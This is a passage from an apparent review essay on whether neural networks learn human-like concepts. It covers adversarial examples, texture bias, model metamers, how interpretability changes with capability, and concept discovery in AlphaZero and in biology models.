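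In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that non-robust features predict labels but doubts that this makes them real properties of cats and dogs. He points out that something can be neither signal nor noise. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, but the lens produced it. In Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when he cycled through one forest, where sunlight flickered between the trees. The jagged shapes he saw predicted the forest perfectly, but they were not part of it. Non-robust features may be artefacts of this kind, which a network creates from something in the data when it processes pictures.

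The cues that networks use and people don't may also be real patterns that people can't see, like the plumage colours that some birds can see and we can't. Buckner suggests that a pattern is less likely to be an artefact if it turns up under many different learning methods, or if scientists can use it to change the thing it describes. The transfer of adversarial examples between network designs is weak evidence of the first kind, since all the designs were image classifiers trained in much the same way. Evidence of the second kind is hard to imagine for photographs of cats but easier for proteins, where a pattern that people can't interpret might still help them make a chain fold differently.

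*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a third explanation, attributing adversarial examples to superposition. If many features overlap, small changes to dozens of unrelated ones could together make a network wrongly detect a cat. The features themselves might then be familiar to people, and only the way the network stores them would be at fault. This explanation would still have to account for how a new network, with its own directions, learns about real cats from the altered pictures.

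Altered images can also fool people. Buckner describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which people who saw such images only briefly often mistook a cat for a dog. Zhou and Firestone showed people images that look like nonsense but that classifiers label with confidence, and asked them which label a machine would give. For most of the images, people guessed right more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that classifiers capture what things look like to people, but can't distinguish what looks like an object from what is one.

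Both results make the cues seem less alien, but neither shows that people use them. A person who guesses that a machine would call some orange stripes a school bus has noticed a resemblance, but doesn't mistake the stripes for a bus. People who mistake a picture of a cat for a dog at a glance see the cat when they have time to look properly, whereas a classifier gives the same wrong answer however often it processes the picture.

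### Texture and shape

Some of the cues that classifiers use are visible to people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, with no hint about whether shape or surface mattered. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the surface, the share that matched the shape was as follows.

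| | Answers that matched the shape |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks were trained on ImageNet, where texture is nearly enough to classify the photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's shape, still had the right answer among its top five for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

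Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape in 81% of cases, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the original photographs. It was also more accurate under nearly every type of distortion they tested, though it had not been trained on any of them. So training on the original photographs had rewarded a preference for texture that the design did not require, as the partial-overlap view predicts.

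A network's shape score on this test depends partly on how much texture the pictures contain. A picture of a cat covered in elephant skin usually has elephant skin in the background too. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did, even though the networks had learned nothing new about shape.

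In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened shape, texture or colour one at a time, instead of setting the cues against each other, and measured how much the performance of people and networks fell. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape (the outline of an ear, for example), though newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

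The two papers' results may be compatible, even though their titles contradict each other. A network can find both texture and local shape in a small patch of an image. People use the overall arrangement of the parts, which is why they can recognize a cat from a line drawing. In both accounts, the older networks relied on local features.

Learning from language seems to make networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that image classifiers relied much less on texture when their training also used language. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested chat models that accept images, including LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Asking about shape often produced about the same answers as a neutral question, while asking about texture changed the answers more. These models evidently encode both cues, and the wording of the question affects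 which one decides the answer. They therefore differ from people less than they would if they did not encode shape. The odd-one-out studies similarly found that networks have the right properties but weigh them differently than people do.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples reveal changes that affect a network but not people, and metamers reveal the reverse. For instance, a layer that recorded only the sum of two pixels' brightnesses would respond the same way to 0.9 and 0.1 as to 0.5 and 0.5.

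Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for real networks:

1. They gave a network a photograph and recorded the activity at one stage.
2. They started a second picture from random noise.
3. They adjusted its pixels, leaving the network alone, until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage.
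4. They kept the picture only if the match was far closer than between two random photographs and the network gave both pictures the same label.

People then had to say which of 16 categories each picture belonged to. If a network ignored only what people ignore, its metamers would be easy to recognise. People easily recognised metamers from early stages because these looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage, and for the last stages of all ten standard networks it was close to the rate expected from guessing, about 6%. Many of these pictures looked like noise. Two networks that recognised spoken words gave the same result, with metamers that sounded like noise.

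Neither training on labels nor reliance on texture explained the problem. Metamers from networks that had learned without labels were about as hard to recognise, and so were those from networks trained on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures. A network can therefore rely on shape and still treat noise as a match for a photograph. Adversarial training, in which researchers keep generating adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels, made the metamers much easier to recognise, but those from late stages never became as clear as photographs. Among networks trained in this way, the more robust ones did not reliably have clearer metamers. A network's score on standard comparisons with the brain did not predict how clear its metamers would be either.

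Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Those from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to the other networks too. In general, the metamers that other networks could classify were the ones that people could recognise. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, which counts against the idea that networks are converging on a single non-human way of seeing. Several of these networks had learned from the same photographs, so the result also counts against full convergence.

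Networks can learn the same useful patterns, because those patterns improve performance on the training data, and still differ in what they discard, because the data don't determine it. These differences are therefore compatible with the finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks. No training photograph was a field of noise, for example, so training didn't teach the networks to distinguish noise from dogs. For the same reason, a metamer shows how many other images would produce the same response, not which cues a network uses on real photographs.

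*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adds evidence for convergence. What several networks had in common was closer to human vision than what any of them had alone. Late-stage metamers of a single network were still unrecognisable, but a picture matched to several networks at once could look natural and be recognisable to people.

People may also have private metamers. Nobody can check, because making them would require recording the activity of every relevant neuron in someone's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design removed many of the networks' peculiarities, so a system can recognise things without them.

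### Whether scale and robust training close the gap

The gap in accuracy between people and models has largely closed on ordinary distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and current vision models on artificial distortions, such as mosaics and glitches, that were probably absent from the models' training data. The best models matched or slightly outdid people, and models were usually better on pictures with parts covered or brightness altered. People had been far ahead a few years earlier, and the convergence view predicts this kind of change for shortcuts.

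Equal accuracy can hide different mistakes, however. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the mistakes themselves. One of their measures, error consistency, asks whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

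Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 80% of pictures, they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A second measure is how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label.

Xu and colleagues sorted the distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy, and excluded those that left people guessing. No network agreed with people nearly as much as two people agreed with each other on average. Models trained on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks were fairly human-like on mild distortions, but their agreement with people collapsed on some severe ones. Vision transformers, a newer design, showed the reverse pattern. They were usually more accurate than convolutional networks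 on clear pictures, but their mistakes on mildly distorted ones were the least human-like of all. They had learned the same 16 categories as people but distinguished them in a different way.

On mildly distorted images, though, several networks came close to matching people's wrong labels. For example, a network may label a picture "bear" when a person makes the same mistake. The study's models trained on captioned images, CLIP and BLIP, are several years older than today's chat models, so newer systems might agree with people more.

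*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared how well vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images resisted deliberate attacks. Robustness grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain required multiplying the data. Data quality mattered more than quantity, and even the best models failed on images that people found easy.

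Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how far a network's categories extend beyond people's. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was more than 90% sure that it was, say, a cat. After collecting many such pictures, they estimated in how many independent directions the pictures varied:

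d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance in one direction and D is the number of values in a picture. If all the variance lies in one direction, d is 1. If it is spread evenly over all of them, d is D.

| Set of CIFAR-10 pictures (D = 3,072) | d |
| --- | --- |
| Real photographs of one category | about 10 |
| Pictures that an ordinary classifier confidently accepts | about 3,060 |
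| Pictures that the most robust classifiers confidently accept | about 250 |

CLIP was no better than the ordinary classifier. Salvatore and colleagues made noise-like pictures that CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" with a score of at least 0.6, about twice what a real photograph typically gets for a simple caption. These pictures varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and so did the ones they made for a string of random letters.

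The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the photographs in a collection are only a sample of what people would accept as a cat, which also includes cartoons, sketches and badly speckled prints. The true human figure must therefore be higher than 10. The evidence from the noise pictures doesn't depend on that figure, since nobody would call them cats. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better also accepted a narrower range of pictures. The most robust network still classified only about 71% of attacked photographs correctly. For a few of its categories, including horse, dog and deer, the pictures grown from noise began to look like the animal. Robust training therefore moves a network's category boundaries closer to people's, but so far not most of the way.

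Salvatore and colleagues expect something similar in language models, where a huge number of gibberish texts would probably lead the model to predict any given next word, but they did not measure this.

Imitating how people learn to see may work better than adding data. Babies begin with blurred vision and poor sensitivity to contrast and colour. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training pictures sharpened on a similar schedule. These networks relied on shape more than any reported before, and they resisted distortions and attacks better. Like the repainted pictures and adversarial training, the schedule changed which cues the networks used by changing what they learned from. This supports partial overlap more than either rival view. Defenders of convergence can point to the newer models' accuracy on distorted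 pictures, but they would also have to explain why training on 22 billion images did not remove cues that babies never learn to use.

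## Whether systems that outperform people use concepts people lack

Chris Olah expects networks' concepts to become easier to read as the networks approach human skill, and harder to read once they pass it. Evan Hubinger set out this prediction under his username, evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, and Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate. The predicted curve has four parts:

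- Very simple models, such as a formula with a few coefficients, are easy to read.
- Somewhat larger networks are confusing, because they lack room for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes.
- Networks near human skill have clear concepts that people recognise. Olah finds InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier.
- Beyond human skill, the concepts stay clear but become more and more alien.

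In the comments, someone asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game go, would fall on the curve. He called his answer wild speculation. He thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped people could understand them with effort. He expects concepts on the falling part of the curve to take more and more work to master, but to be extremely useful to anyone who does. He said even ordinary vision networks contain unfamiliar concepts, and that studying them had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

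To confirm the prediction, researchers would need a series of similar systems, from weak to superhuman, and one measure of readability that works for all of them. Readability should peak near human skill and then fall. They would also have to show that the fall came from the concepts themselves, since a network could become harder to read by packing familiar features into more overlapping directions. Daniel Filan makes the related point, in a review published with evhub's post, that people easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists still struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring of a brain.

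### Whether better vision models are easier to read

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the rising part of the curve in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw the pictures that activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. Larger models were no easier to interpret than smaller ones, and more training data, a different design or a different training method didn't help either.

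Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the most activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out the new picture that looked more like the least activating ones. ResNet-50 had originally scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% against 80%, but its improvement over these baselines is smaller.

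Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks in which participants didn't have to rule out a wrong picture. They studied a feature from a sparse autoencoder, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture or described it in their own words. The click score is 100 at the spot where the feature is most active and 50 where its activity equals its average over the picture. The agreement score measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were.

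| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The four general-purpose models at the bottom were harder to read than ViT-B, an ordinary classifier of about the same size. Readability did not follow performance on any benchmark examined. It was higher for models whose features respond to small regions of a picture, and for models whose broad categories match people's. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features but were worst at predicting where those features would respond.

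A comparison of only six models could easily miss a moderate link between performance and readability. All six are also far stronger than AlexNet, so the rise in readability that Olah described might have ended below the level of the weakest one. Still, the results give no reason to expect the next, better vision model to be easier to read. To test the fall in readability, researchers need a task such as chess, at which machines clearly surpass people and for which there is a good record of what people know.

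### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to find out when in training, and in which layers, the network came to represent a broad range of human chess concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, analysed how AlphaZero's play developed. According to the version published later, the probes recovered many of these concepts accurately from the trained network. Many became recoverable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was growing fastest. A second method, which used no human labels, also found several patterns in the network's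 activity that people could interpret.

AlphaZero trained without human games or any reward for playing like a person, so human-made data can't explain why it learned these concepts. People invented the rules of chess, but the rules don't include strategy. Some strategic ideas seem to be useful to anyone who wants to win, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. However, a concept that a probe can recover may play no part in choosing a move.

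### Searching for concepts absent from human games

Probing for human concepts can't reveal concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They first looked for layers where such concepts might be. They fed the network thousands of positions from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in which its activity varied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games filled 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In layer 23 the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The difference is only 3–5%, but it suggested that these two layers might hold something that human games do not bring out. The search then went as follows:

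1. The researchers picked positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61%. Whatever settles such positions is probably something that AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position they took the best line of play that AlphaZero's search had found, along with several inferior lines, and recorded the network's activity after each move.
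3. They looked for a direction v along which the activity was higher in the best line than in the inferior ones. For a plan that avoids something, it had to be lower.
4. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated the best line from an inferior one. These positions serve as examples of the concept.

The third step is an optimisation problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_n|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

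where z⁺ₜ is the activity in the best line and z⁻ₜ the activity in an inferior one. Keeping the sum small gives most neurons a weight of zero, so that v represents as little as possible besides the concept. A hypothetical layer with three neurons shows how this works.

| Move | Best line | Inferior line | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Second | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, −2, 1) |

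A v of all zeros would satisfy the inequality, so this example requires the best line to score at least 1 higher at each move. The smallest v that meets this requirement is (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first neuron. That neuron might track, for instance, how freely White's pieces can move.

Most of the directions found this way were of no interest, since some represented known concepts and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They kept only concepts for which the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

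The next filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction, first from the main directions of activity in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This test removed another 27.1%, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

Because the novelty filter measures only what grandmasters play, it could let through an idea that every grandmaster understands but rarely has the chance to use.

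### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new ones on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

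| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last figure may be a misprint, since Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

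In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it further along the diagonal, waits for Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This takes two bishop moves instead of one, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king. White can later give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total, and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

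Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the 13 concepts count as independent results, the spread of the gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be pure luck but is much weaker evidence.

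The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The study compared the student networks with networks trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may have learned only to look for odd moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. Each player also studied different concepts, so no concept was tested on more than one player.

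It is also uncertain how new the concepts are. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, and only their combination in this position surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues count both knowledge that people lack and new ways of combining existing knowledge as superhuman. They suggest that people learn fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies its ideas more freely. If so, AlphaZero differs from grandmasters partly in how much weight it gives to familiar ideas, much as vision models differ from people in the odd-one-out task.

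Some of AlphaZero's advantage also comes from calculation. A person who could look as far ahead might find the queen sacrifice without any new concept. The experiment can't separate the effect of new concepts from that of deeper calculation, because the concepts came from lines the search had already calculated.

### Human concepts in a chess model that does not search

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) got around this difficulty in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* by studying a model that plays at grandmaster level without search, choosing moves directly. They trained probes at four of its 18 layers to recognise six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically 50–65% accurate by layer 15. Guessing would be about 50% accurate. They conclude that the representations that win games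 drift away from human thinking.

The results do not fully support this conclusion. The early layers are close to the input, which describes the whole board, so a probe there may be computing the concept itself rather than detecting it in the model. Late layers produce the choice of move, and may no longer contain information that isn't needed for it. The researchers may also have tested for the wrong version of a concept, as happened at first with the Othello network. Most importantly, Lomasov and colleagues compared layers within one model, while Olah's prediction is about stronger and weaker models. To test it, researchers would repeat the probes on versions of the model that play at different levels.

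In another experiment, Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces start in random places on the back row. Probes trained on ordinary positions were less accurate there. For knight outposts, squares where a knight is safe from enemy pawns, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They infer that the model had memorised patterns instead of learning the general concept. The model's rating also drops in Chess960, from about 2,750 to nearer amateur level, which supports their inference. So the model may have a narrower version of the human concept, tied to familiar openings, rather than one that goes beyond it.

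### Features in models of living cells

In biology, people can't simply look up the right answer, and a model's unfamiliar features might describe something nobody has discovered. Geneformer and scGPT are two models trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted more than 107,000 features from their 30 layers and compared them with databases of known genes, proteins and pathways. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched something in the databases, depending on the layer and model.

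Some of the unmatched features might represent unknown biology, but others might reflect how laboratories collected the data or be artifacts of the sparse autoencoder. The matches also need to be compared with a baseline, because some features would match an entry in a large database by chance.

A feature that describes a real mechanism should help predict what happens when somebody intervenes in a cell. The models did badly on this test. Kendiukhov found signs of regulatory logic in the features for at most a few transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Adding data from several tissues raised the number to only 5 of 48.

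In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov deleted features in these models one at a time and recorded how later features changed. About 53% of the resulting links made biological sense. Kendiukhov also compared the models' predictions with experiments in which biologists turned down particular genes in real cells. The models predicted the direction of change correctly 56.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models had learned which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes control others.

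Biologists call this co-expression, and it is a familiar concept. The models may well contain co-expression patterns that no biologist has described, but those patterns would not be a new concept of how cells work. The models resemble the transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law, in that neither needed the deeper account to predict its data. The case for a new concept would be more convincing if an unmatched feature led to a prediction about living cells that an experiment then confirmed.

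### New concepts and concepts beyond human reach

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of machine concept that people lack. People could come to understand some of them through effort, translation or a good explanation. Others would be impossible to translate into human terms, and the essay calls only these alien. It describes a conjecture at the heart of interpretability research that networks have few or no alien concepts that matter to their behaviour.

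Under this definition, AlphaZero's plans are new but not alien, if the grandmasters actually learned them. The small network's method of adding numbers on five circles is also new but not alien, since people can follow it, even though they would be unlikely to use it.

The second example shows an intermediate kind of concept, one that a person can understand but can't use unaided. Suppose the value of a chess position depended on the exact placement of 20 pieces, with no shorter summary. A person could write the rule down and check it with a computer, but would never see at a glance that it applied, the way people can see a fork or a pinned knight. As machines improve, concepts of this sort may become common well before any that people can't understand at all.

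There is hardly any evidence about concepts that people could not grasp. Such a concept could have passed Schut and colleagues' filters, because they check whether another network can learn a concept but not whether people can. The grandmasters got worse on two concepts, but four puzzles are far too few to show that a grandmaster can't learn a concept.

In a modified version of the experiment, researchers could look for a concept that student networks reliably learn from a few dozen examples, then teach it to many strong players over months, using explanations as well as puzzles. If the players still couldn't learn it, that would be serious evidence that people can't grasp the concept. Even then, someone might later find a better way to explain it. Students now learn physics that the best minds of the eighteenth century would have needed years of preparation to follow.

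People can also learn from a machine without looking inside it. Filan notes that strong go programs changed players' views on which corner sequences favour which side, because players studied the programs' moves and estimates. When he wrote his review, about a year after the 2019 post, he knew of no new go knowledge that had come from the programs' internals. The chess experiment has since come closer to producing such knowledge, although the grandmasters still learned by watching moves.

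For language models, the evidence is thinner. A model that beats experts at a task may have a concept they lack, but its advantage may also come from training on more text, trying more approaches or tracking more details at once. Schut and colleagues think their approach could work for other systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero. Mathematics seems the most promising place to try it on a language model, because computers can check many answers and there is a long written record of human work. Researchers could look for directions in the model's activations that it uses in its own successful proofs but not when it processes human ones, and then test whether mathematicians can learn to use the concepts those directions represent.

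The comparison would be harder than in chess, because a language model learns from the human record and AlphaZero did not. Present tools would also not be enough on their own, since the J-lens and the labels on sparse autoencoders' features both rely on existing words. A concept new to people would tend to appear as noise or be labeled as the nearest familiar concept.
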